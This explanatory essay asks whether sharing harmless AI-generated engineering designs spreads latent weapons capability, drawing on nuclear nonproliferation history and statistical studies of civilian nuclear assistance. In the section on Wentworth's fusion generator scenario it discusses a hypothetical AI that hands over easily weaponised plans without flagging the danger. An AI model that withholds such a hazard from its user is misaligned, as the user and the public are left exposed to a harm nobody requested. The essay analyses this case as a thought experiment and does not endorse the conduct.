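# Whether sharing harmless AI-generated engineering designs spreads dangerous latent capabilities

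## What is a latent capability, and how does civilian nuclear technology carry one?

A latent capability is the ability to produce a weapon sooner or more cheaply, held by someone who has neither built one nor decided to. The idea comes from nuclear policy. Governments have known since the 1940s that a country learning to run power reactors also learns things a bomb program would need, and they have argued ever since about how much this matters. AI systems can now turn a request in plain language into a working engineering design, and some of those designs may bring their recipients closer to a weapon even if nobody asked for one. AI-generated designs have almost no history to examine, so the obvious place to look for evidence is the record of civilian nuclear technology, which covers some seventy years.

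A benign design is a technical design that people request, produce and share for a peaceful purpose. A technology is dual use if it has civilian applications and also military or harmful ones. A design can be both, because "benign" refers to people's intentions, not to every way the design could be used.

Suppose the residents of an apartment block keep losing their keys, and one of them asks an engineer for plans for a cheap key-copying machine. The plans are a benign design, but the machine is dual use because it can copy a neighbor's key as easily as the owner's. Once it is built, any resident could burgle another apartment more easily. The block now has a latent capability for burglary, even though nobody has decided to use it and most residents never will. The size of that capability depends on how hard the other steps are. Somebody has to build the machine from the plans, learn to cut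 a key that works, and get hold of the neighbor's key. If getting the key was always the hard part, the plans have added very little.

### What AI systems design now

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Georgia, describes the most complete example so far, in which an AI agent (a language model that carries out long tasks with software and machines) designed, built and tested a circuit board. A person asked for a filter to remove the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity from a signal. The agent set the numerical requirement, drew the circuit and the board, and ran the job in a simulated copy of its workbench. The simulation exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have failed a good board. After the person approved the agent's plan with one typed sentence, a robot arm, a circuit printer and a part-placing machine built the board, and the agent tested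 it. Building and testing took 2 hours 39 minutes with no human action. The board cut the hum by a factor of about 340, against a required 100. It also weakened some low frequencies that it should have let through, and the agent traced the cause and drew an improved version.

A notch filter is a simple circuit, and the Georgia bench had every machine needed to make it. AI can also design more complicated electronics. According to Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), the company's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board a little over a year earlier. By November 2026, Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and all three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

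AI-generated designs for large structures are further from being built. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, had an AI system design the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The system ran structural and wave simulations and used the failures to revise its proposals. The design uses 8.1 percent less steel per megawatt than a comparable foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The China Classification Society, which reviews the safety of ships and offshore structures, granted approval in principle after three rounds of questions. That approval covers only the concept. Detailed design and inspection of the fabrication are still to come, and Yu and colleagues report no built foundation.

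Rockets are an obvious example of dual-use technology. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University used an AI system to design four hobby rockets, which people then printed, assembled and launched. All four flew stably, and two were fit to fly again.

MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes a student contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in spring 2026. Seven teams, with 31 undergraduates in all, had four weeks and nearly unlimited access to leading AI models to design and build a small jet engine. One team with no gas turbine experience relied heavily on AI to compare designs. It was the only finalist whose test combustor lit on the first attempt, but its full engine later seized when the rotor rubbed against the housing. The winners, who had taken courses on such engines and mostly distrusted the AI, built an engine that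 started and produced thrust. Two engines are far too few to show whether AI helped or hurt, and the winners also knew more to begin with. The contest is more informative about manufacturing, which Zoltán Spakovszky, one of the professors in charge, said remained the slowest step. Students also found that the suppliers who delivered in time were the ones they knew personally.

The AI could give those students mostly explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on in documents or files. Some of the knowledge the winners brought was tacit, the skill and judgment that people gain by practice or from one another and that documents do not fully convey.

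None of these projects had anything to do with weapons of mass destruction, but *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general concern about ordinary engineering. If AI makes engineering cheaper or more capable, then either more technical problems become solvable or more people can solve them. Either change raises the chance that somebody creates something harmful, as long as regulation stays the same. Mechanics, fluid dynamics and electrical engineering are not weapons knowledge in themselves, but they make such knowledge easier to apply, partly because a weapons project needs a good deal of supporting equipment. Göpfert and colleagues add that a country could switch more easily from civilian to military work if it relied less on human experts, whose specialties change slowly. This reasoning suggests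 that the risk would rise, but it doesn't measure by how much.

### Where nuclear power and nuclear weapons overlap

As early as 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a US government study of how to put atomic energy under international control, concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy rest on the same industry and technology. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, quotes that conclusion at the start of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), then explains where the two overlap.

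A country that wants nuclear electricity has to train physicists and engineers, and their basic skills would also serve a weapons program and reduce its expected cost. Power reactors add to this latent capability because splitting uranium atoms to make heat also produces plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a nuclear weapon. Even light water reactors, by far the most common type of power reactor, produce it.

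The plutonium can't be used in a weapon until a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. A country may also reprocess fuel for civilian reasons, to reduce its nuclear waste or recycle the plutonium into new fuel. Enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of the readily fissile form of uranium, also have both civilian and military uses. They can produce the low level of enrichment that most power reactors need or the high level that weapons need, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors has much of what it needs to enrich it for weapons. Many countries run reactors without either kind of plant, buying their fuel abroad and storing it once it is spent.

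Those two kinds of plant matter because getting weapon-usable material has been the main obstacle for states seeking a bomb. The fissile form makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a state has to produce either one in large, costly plants that take years to master and are hard to hide. But the basic physics of a chain reaction has been in textbooks for decades. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its money on the plants that made the material and only a small fraction on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

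Producing fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, so analysts usually measure latent nuclear capability, or nuclear latency, by enrichment and reprocessing plants. For the same reason, the content of a shared design matters more than how advanced it looks. An unremarkable design that made fissile material easier to produce would be far more serious than a sophisticated one that did not.

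### The bargain over peaceful use

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology secret, even from its allies. President Dwight Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 in a speech to the United Nations that proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The American program that followed, Atoms for Peace, provided research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency he had proposed, was founded in 1957.

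The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 and now with about 190 members, formalized this exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and are promised help obtaining it, and the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers agree to negotiate toward disarmament. Article IV, on the right to peaceful use, does not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name. Miller reads it as broad enough to cover both, and quotes critics who call it a "giant loophole." Governments still disagree about how far the right extends.

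Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors carry them out, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept them. Safeguards make diversion riskier because a state might be caught. But the state keeps the plant and the skills of the people who run it, so it can pass every inspection and still have a large latent capability.

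In 1974 India, which had received civilian nuclear help from abroad, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to Varnum's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, the test convinced many American officials that they needed major new measures, and the United States led the effort to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. The group's members, which are countries that export nuclear technology, agree on common conditions for those exports.

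### Latency, pursuit and hedging

Nuclear latency, or having the means to build a nuclear weapon, differs from trying to build one. Miller counts both pursuit (taking serious steps toward nuclear weapons) and acquisition (obtaining them) as proliferation. Latency is neither, and a state can remain latent indefinitely. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, names Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that enrich uranium under safeguards and have no intention of building weapons. Their enrichment is documented, but their lack of intention is a judgment, and a future government might decide to use the same plants for weapons.

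RSIS treats latency as a line that a country crosses when it masters enrichment, after which it could build a bomb quickly. For many purposes it is more useful to treat latency as a matter of degree. A reactor without an enrichment plant, or a generation of trained engineers, may save a later weapons program some time or money but still leave it years from a bomb. Any contribution from an AI-generated design would most likely be a partial gain of this kind, which a yes-or-no test would miss.

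The traditional view, which Miller summarizes before disputing how much it explains, is that a nuclear energy program could contribute to a weapons program in three ways. It could supply the means, which would make states more likely both to start a weapons program and to finish it. It could supply a motive, because a nuclear establishment with budgets and prestige to defend may lobby for a bomb. It could also supply cover, because a state with power reactors has an innocent explanation for buying sensitive equipment. Cover would not push a state to start a weapons program, but it would help one that had already started. Latent capability in the strict sense concerns only the means. This distinction matters for AI designs because a file can make a weapon easier to build without making anyone want one.

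Some states deliberately keep open the option of building a nuclear weapon, a policy called hedging. A hedging government develops or keeps civilian technology that would shorten the path to a weapon, but stops short of pursuing one. Latency, unlike hedging, can arise by accident when a state develops nuclear technology for electricity.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a country wants nuclear technology for commercial reasons or as a hedge. Varnum wrote around the end of 2012 that several countries near Iran and North Korea had become interested in nuclear power, "perhaps in some cases as insurance" in case those two proved difficult to manage. But there are also ordinary commercial reasons for such interest. Russia holds more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, RSIS notes, and a US law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, so a country may want its own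 plant to be sure of fuel. An enrichment plant built for that reason would give a future weapons program the same start as one built as a hedge.

A government's refusal to give up a technology is also weak evidence. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and so chose power reactors without the most sensitive part of the latency. After interviews in Ankara and Istanbul, Varnum judged that Turkey would never have signed on those terms, although it had no near-term interest in enrichment or reprocessing. One Turkish contact said it would be unfair to decide for future generations, who might need the fuel. That reason could be sincere, or the refusal could be a hedge.

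## Why might a helpful AI design be dangerous to share?

Governments that exported reactors in the 1950s knew that the technology could help a weapons program, but a person who asks an AI system for a new design may have no such warning. John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) is a thought experiment about that situation. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, have discussed it since.

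In the story, someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to OpenAI's GPT language models, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works as intended. Its owner posts the plans online, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean power. But the owner never thought to ask GPT-N whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes. Eventually other people work it out, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

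Nobody in the story lied, and the AI supplied what its user requested. The disaster depends on four conditions. Wentworth argues for three of them: the user didn't know which safety question to ask, the AI answered only the question it got, and nobody could recall the plans once they were public. He stipulates the fourth, that converting the generator is easy, and much of the story's horror comes from that assumption.

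### Would anyone notice the danger?

Wentworth retold the story in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) and called the failure to ask the right question the root problem. People can easily see how a table saw might hurt them, but he expects them to miss the dangers of what they use powerful AI for. The main attraction of a very capable AI is that it can handle problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to spot the dangers in those problems. He compares this to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw.

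In the history of nuclear weapons, people have sometimes misjudged their own designs and sometimes seen a hazard long before it was practical. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one of the materials would behave. They were outstanding scientists and had specifically tried to predict the size of the explosion. But the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, about five years before anyone discovered fission, and saw the danger early enough to urge colleagues not to publish. Szilard, however, was a specialist who had come up with the idea himself, while the owner of the garage generator only typed a request.

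The claim that an AI answers only the question it gets holds up less well today. In 2020 language models mostly continued the text a user gave them. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if 99 percent of the people who invent a dangerous fusion reactor see the danger and keep quiet, everything in print about it comes from the 1 percent who missed the danger, and a model that imitates print will imitate them. AI companies now train their models further, to decline requests for weapons and to point out obvious hazards, so a current system might well mention the bomb unprompted. It would still have to identify the problem, and the user would have to judge whether its answer was right, which limits how far an AI can check its own designs.

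The argument doesn't depend on a silent AI either. In 2022 Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth whether the story would work equally well with a human inventor who reached the same design after years of effort. If so, Byrnes thought, ordinary precautions such as training inventors to look for unintended consequences would help, but no person or AI would ever catch everything. "Basically, yeah," Wentworth answered. His point was that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to design things.

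A human inventor could make the same mistake, but AI increases the number of designs and reduces how much their owners need to understand. Someone who has spent years developing a generator knows how it works and has had time to notice what else it could do, unlike someone who received the plans last week.

### Can anyone take a design back?

Some people have proposed making AI safer by allowing it to take only reversible actions. Wentworth objects that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI unable to share any would be nearly useless. The point about irreversibility is the hardest part of his argument to dispute, because withdrawing a file achieves little once strangers have copied it.

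However, an owner can show the plans to one manufacturer, sell finished machines without the plans, or publish everything. Only publication makes the design permanently available to everyone. The owner in the story goes straight to publication because it seems to carry no risk.

### How often would such mistakes happen?

One commenter found the post too obvious to be worth arguing about, writing that nothing is inherently safe and that nobody would give a knife to a baby. In the commenter's view, an argument for taking a risk seriously has to show that its probability multiplied by its harm is reasonably high. The commenter also defended "tool AI", systems that answer requests without pursuing goals of their own, saying its supporters had claimed only that a tool wouldn't work against people, not that people couldn't hurt themselves with it.

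Wentworth answered with a story about an airplane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the gear lever fixed the problem. Before that, somebody was bound to pull the wrong lever now and then, however careful pilots tried to be. He argued that, likewise, if an AI system's designers deal with a danger, there is one chance of failure, but if they leave it to users, there is another chance every time someone uses the system.

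The arithmetic supports him when there are many users. If each use carries an independent chance *p* of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance per use and a million uses, that is about 63 percent.

The commenter thought this made much more sense but was still too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and take more care. If rates keep falling toward zero, as they could, the total number of accidents stays limited. Suppose the one-in-a-million chance of disaster halves after every million uses. The expected number of disasters is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2.

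An expected lifetime total of two accidents would be excellent for cut fingers but terrible for homemade thermonuclear weapons, since the chance of at least one disaster would still be about 86 percent. People also learn from accidents mostly by having them, which works badly when a single accident can destroy a city. But if the chance per use starts at one in a billion, the same calculation gives a lifetime chance of only about 0.2 percent. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely a disastrous mistake is to begin with, which Wentworth doesn't estimate. His answer shows that mistakes will happen if safety depends on every user, but not that grave ones will be common.

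Another commenter noted that pilots confused the levers because they were side by side, and asked how close useful AI outputs are to disastrous ones. A reply in the thread offered a better comparison, a panel with many switches and dials, where a setting that reliably extends the flaps will also retract the landing gear under some rare combination that nobody has tried. This explains how a danger could stay hidden from honest users, but not how many designs contain one. In the nuclear case, the distance between useful and dangerous designs varies enormously. An enrichment plant for reactor fuel is very close to one for weapons, while a circuit that filters out mains hum is nowhere near a weapon.

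### Is this misuse or misalignment?

Another commenter argued that Wentworth had described misuse, not misalignment, because dangerous technology could become available to everyone even if AI systems did exactly what their users wanted. Misuse would call for different remedies, such as keeping a model's weights (the files needed to run it) private and limiting what released models can do. Wentworth's post suggests otherwise. He argues that the more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own understanding of what people want. The owner of the generator certainly didn't want bombs to become widely available, so by that standard an AI that hands over the plans without comment has failed its user.

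In the usual kind of misuse, the person who asks the AI for help means harm, so an AI company can watch for suspicious requests. When a helpful design is shared, both the request and the decision to publish are innocent, and the harm comes later from a stranger who may never have used the AI. One reply in the thread pointed out that restricting access to the AI would therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because a small, well-meaning group could still release the plans without thinking to ask about bombs.

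### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of danger an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Both a detailed blueprint and a bare idea can be information hazards.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard discovers this and wants to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would leave idle researchers guessing at the reason, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery anyway.

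Anyone who finds a danger in a published design faces a milder form of Szilard's problem, because a public warning that helps careful people avoid the danger also helps everyone else find it.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people can't un-invent a technology. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals from acting, and states can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at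 great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something as bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

This extends Wentworth's story to cover who receives the plans. When a design goes to everyone, the good sense of the average recipient offers little protection, because the outcome depends on the most dangerous person able to carry it out. Bostrom also argues that the more damage a single incident would do, the harder it can be to cause and still leave the world vulnerable. He allows that a vulnerability can close again if protection becomes affordable, even though the knowledge remains.

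Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other private organization has ever had them. Bostrom attributes this largely to luck in how physics works. He thinks good policy helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but could hardly have prevented the spread of nuclear weapons if physics had allowed people to make them from glass and batteries.

People disagree about whether technology is moving toward easy mass destruction. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and very fast technological progress could bring further weapons or make their use more likely. But states built those nuclear arsenals, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. In *Vulnerable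 World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy. A black ball would be a sudden change, so the lack of a past trend can't rule one out, but it does mean that the case for one rests on argument rather than a measured trend.

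### From a shared design to harm

Wentworth's story moves quickly from the published plans to the homemade bomb. One commenter objected that Wentworth treats the design as the only obstacle, when a bomb-maker would also have to get materials and hide the work. Six things have to be true for any shared design to cause harm.

1. A harmful use of the design exists.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone who has noticed wants to use it.
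4. That person has the materials.
5. That person has the skill, some of which no document conveys.
6. Nobody stops them.

The harm happens only if all of these conditions hold. In the fusion story, the harmful use exists by assumption. Someone who wanted to pursue it could almost certainly get the materials, have the skill and escape the police, since a device that anyone can build in a garage needs no rare material or unusual skill, and no police force could watch every garage. The only open question is whether someone will both notice the harmful use and want it, and with billions of people able to see the plans, somebody eventually will. Real nuclear weapons are different because the materials are so hard to get.

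The chance of harm is the product of the six probabilities, provided that each is the chance of that step given all the steps before it. This condition matters because the steps are related. A government that wants a weapon can usually also pay for materials and hire skilled people, so multiplying six separate averages, taken over everyone in the world, would badly understate the danger from governments. Anyone can also make a risk look negligible by splitting it into enough steps and guessing a little low at each.

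### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The risk added by sharing a design is the harm expected if someone shares it minus the harm expected if they don't. Even a perfect estimate of the harm that follows sharing could overstate this risk, because some of that harm might have happened anyway. Other people can invent the same design or find another way to make the same weapon.

The first Soviet atomic bomb shows how much this subtraction can matter. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet program, which tested a bomb in 1949. Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, writes that the program would still have succeeded within another year or two without espionage. On that estimate, the spies sped up the bomb by a year or two, which was serious in the early Cold War, but much less so than giving the Soviet Union a bomb it could not have built itself.

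Suppose an AI designs a cheap machine for small workshops, and its owner is deciding whether to post the plans online. If someone converted the machine into a weapon, the attack would kill 10,000 people. All the numbers here are invented, and the example covers the next ten years.

| Step, given the steps before it | Plans shared | Plans not shared |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful use exists | 10% | 10% |
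| Someone notices it | 50% | 40% |
| Someone who has noticed wants to use it | 20% | 20% |
| That person has the materials | 10% | 10% |
| That person has the skill | 20% | 10% |
| Nobody stops them | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first row is the same in both columns because it depends only on the machine. Keeping the plans private only slightly lowers the chance that someone notices the harmful use, since other people are likely to design similar machines. It halves the chance that an attacker has the skill, because the attacker would have less to work from. The added risk from sharing is 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6 expected deaths. Using 1.0 as the added risk would overstate it by two-thirds.

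Added risk includes only harm, so the owner still has to compare it with the benefits. On these figures, if publishing the plans would prevent even one fatal workshop accident, sharing them would save lives on average.

The added risk is most sensitive to the steps that were originally hardest. If the machine also made the scarce material easy to produce, any would-be attacker with the plans could have it. The materials figure in the first column would rise from 10 to 100 percent, the expected deaths would rise to 10, and the added risk would become 9.6, sixteen times what it was. If the plans instead made the attacker impossible to stop, the chance of not being stopped would only double, from 50 to 100 percent, and the added risk would be 1.6.

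A small added risk per design can also become large when many designs are shared. An engineer might publish a few dozen designs in a career, while an AI system could produce thousands in a year. If people shared a thousand designs, each with the original figures, and the risks simply added up, the expected death toll would be 600, even though an attack using any one design would be very unlikely.

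## Did civilian nuclear assistance make weapons programs more likely?

Civilian nuclear assistance is the transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how between states for peaceful purposes. Governments have provided it to much of the world since the 1950s, and most recipients never tried to build a bomb. Political scientists can test whether this assistance makes weapons easier to build by checking whether countries that received a lot of it started or finished more weapons programs than similar countries that received little.

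Several studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to have weapons programs. The evidence is strongest for help with enrichment and reprocessing. Researchers disagree about help with reactors and training, which is closer to sharing an ordinary design. The effect of the help is also hard to separate from countries' reasons for wanting it.

### Peaceful agreements and weapons programs

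In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) made the broadest claim, that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons program and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He used a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He developed the argument further in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

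Peaceful nuclear assistance, like a nuclear power program, could make a weapons program more likely by training people and lowering the program's expected cost. Fuhrmann cites Iran, where American civilian nuclear assistance between 1957 and 1979 indirectly strengthened a later weapons program.

The cost argument also explains why threats would matter. Suppose a weapons program would cost a country $6 billion from scratch, or $4 billion if it already had a civilian nuclear industry. A government that feels safe might value a bomb at $1 billion and would not build one at either price. A government with a hostile neighbor might value it at $5 billion and would build one only if it already had the civilian industry. The physicist John Holdren made much the same point in 1983, in a passage that Miller quotes. He argued that a country with nuclear power might build weapons under a provocation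 too weak to justify starting from nothing.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Let *A* be the number of agreements a country has signed and *T* the level of threat it faces. A researcher can then estimate a risk score for each country in each year:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃(*A* × *T*)

A real model would also include wealth, alliances and other factors. A higher score means a higher chance that the country starts a weapons program that year. One more agreement raises the score by *b*₁ + *b*₃*T*, so if *b*₃ is positive, each agreement adds more to the score of a threatened country.

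Fuhrmann found the link even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research reactors. These are the cases in his data closest to sharing knowledge. But a scientist who trains abroad brings home practical skill as well as written knowledge, so the result for training probably overstates the effect of sharing a file alone.

Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, but his statistics support a weaker claim. They describe an average across many agreements, which can rise even if some kinds of help do nothing for a weapons program. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of help, since one agreement might lead to a large reactor, another to a few scientific visits, and a third to nothing. A government that signs many agreements may simply be more ambitious about nuclear technology in general.

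### Help with the hardest step

Sensitive nuclear assistance is help with enrichment, reprocessing, weapon design or weapon-usable material. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig, then at Georgetown University, looked only at this kind of help and left out reactors, scientific exchanges and uranium mining. He counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. A quarter of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000. Of the countries that received no such help, six acquired nuclear weapons, or about 4 percent. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, too late to count in the study.

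Kroenig gives several reasons why sensitive help should matter. A supplier can provide a proven design, so the recipient's engineers don't have to develop their own. The supplier's technicians can build a plant and stay until it works, passing on tacit knowledge. Buying a plant can cost less than developing one, and some suppliers have charged little or nothing. A country that gets help quickly may also acquire a latent capability before other governments can organize pressure.

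Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the hazard is the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. The model starts with a baseline hazard and multiplies it by e^*b* for each factor present, where *b* is the factor's estimated coefficient. For sensitive assistance *b* was 2.093, and e^2.093 is about 8.1. A recipient was therefore about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as a similar country without such help, an increase of 711 percent.

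The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of comparison. Kroenig's standard errors imply the 95 percent confidence ranges in the last column.

| Comparison | Countries | Hazard for recipients, relative to others | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, no adjustment | 156 | 28 times | 4 to 179 |
| All countries, adjusted for other factors | 156 | 8 times | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only countries with weapons programs, adjusted | 18 | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
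| Each recipient matched with a similar non-recipient | 48 | 13 times | 1.7 to 96 |

Adjusting for other factors removes most of the raw difference, because recipients also differed from other countries in other ways. In Kroenig's yearly data, recipients had at least one long-running rival 76 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for other countries. They also passed his test of industrial capacity about three times as often. All four estimates are above one, but they are too imprecise to show whether the effect is modest or very large.

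A large multiple of a small risk can still be small. If a country has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring nuclear weapons each year, its chance over twenty years is about 2 percent. If sensitive assistance makes the yearly risk eight times as high, the twenty-year chance rises to about 15 percent. An increase of 13 percentage points is very serious when the outcome is a nuclear weapon, but the country would still probably not acquire one in that time.

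In Kroenig's model, a country's own industry also appears to matter more than foreign help. Countries that made steel and had at least 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity were about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as similar countries below that level. Sensitive assistance mainly helps countries that can build and run what they receive.

### The disagreement about reactors

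Kroenig also tested whether help with a research or power reactor made a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as we would expect if Fuhrmann is right. Countries that had received such help seemed, if anything, less likely to acquire them. The relationship was negative in every version of the model that included reactor help, and statistically significant in some.

He reported this only in an endnote, and suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working. He also found that treaty members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

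Fuhrmann and Kroenig later debated the subject in the journal that had published Fuhrmann's article. Christoph Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2010).

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann and Kroenig measured different things. Fuhrmann studied both whether countries started weapons programs and whether they succeeded, while Kroenig mainly studied whether they succeeded. Peaceful help could tempt more governments to start without helping many of them finish. Fuhrmann also counted agreements, so a country with twenty scored higher than a country with one. In his reactor test, Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, so the two countries scored the same.

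Kroenig's explanation of the negative result also has a weakness. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the treaty, and suppliers have less reason to refuse it a reactor. Such governments would rarely build a bomb even if the treaty had no influence on them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines whether statistics can ever isolate the treaty's effect. The same doubt applies to any benefit from reactors supplied under the treaty.

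Other research suggests that the type of help matters. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation program that helps member states in areas such as cancer treatment and farming. In a 2014 study that Miller cites, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a higher risk of proliferation among states that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. This doesn't mean that other help, such as a radiotherapy course, has the same effect. The finding is still awkward for the IAEA, which also carries out safeguards inspections.

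A country can also develop the relevant abilities itself. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that states with more latent nuclear capacity, measured by factors such as uranium deposits, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers, had a higher risk of proliferation. Miller compared countries with and without nuclear power and found no significant difference in how often they pursued weapons.

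### Did countries that wanted weapons ask for help?

All these studies face the problem of reverse causation. A government that already wants nuclear weapons has a reason to seek nuclear help, so the wish for a bomb may lead to the help rather than result from it. This is obvious in extreme cases such as Libya, whose leaders already wanted a weapon when they received a design for one from Pakistan.

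If countries that want a bomb are more likely to obtain nuclear help, help and weapons programs can be strongly correlated even if the help has no effect. Imagine 100 countries, of which 10 secretly want a bomb. Eight of those 10 obtain nuclear help, as do 18 of the 90 that don't want one. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a program, whether or not they received help, and none of the others do.

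Four of the 26 countries that receive help start a weapons program, or about 15 percent, compared with one of the 74 that don't, or a little over 1 percent. A researcher who couldn't see what governments secretly wanted would find that recipients were eleven times as likely to start a program, even though the help has no effect in this example.

The order of events alone cannot establish that civilian nuclear assistance caused a weapons program. A government that wants to keep the option of building weapons may collect civilian technology for years before it starts a weapons program. The records would then show a peaceful agreement followed by a weapons program, just as they would if the agreement had caused the program.

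Kroenig partly dealt with this by comparing only countries that already had weapons programs. All 18 wanted a bomb enough to work on one, so desire for a weapon can explain less of the difference between them. The estimated effect fell from 8 times to 4.4. But some of those governments were still more determined than others, and the more determined ones may have looked harder for foreign suppliers and spent more of their own money.

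Looking only at countries that have started weapons programs is a useful check on claims about what helps countries acquire weapons, but it can't show what makes them start programs. Fuhrmann's claim that peaceful help leads to new programs is therefore more vulnerable to reverse causation than Kroenig's claim that sensitive help leads existing programs to succeed.

### Suppliers choose their customers

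Suppliers are also selective about whom they help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same collection of agreements and found that governments provided peaceful nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to build relationships with the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation determined who received help. Commercial competition has also driven many of the more recent agreements.

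These motives could bias the results in either direction. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want nuclear weapons. If suppliers favor such countries, recipients will build more bombs than other countries even if the help is useless. But an ally protected by a nuclear power has less need for its own bomb. If most help goes to such allies, a simple comparison of recipients with other countries will make the help look safer than it is.

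The bias probably makes sensitive assistance look more dangerous than it is. Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that a supplier's strategic position mattered most in whether it provided sensitive help. States were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help if they were much more powerful than the recipient, because a powerful state has more to lose when a weaker one gets the bomb. Suppliers may also prefer countries that look likely to succeed, but this would be hard to measure.

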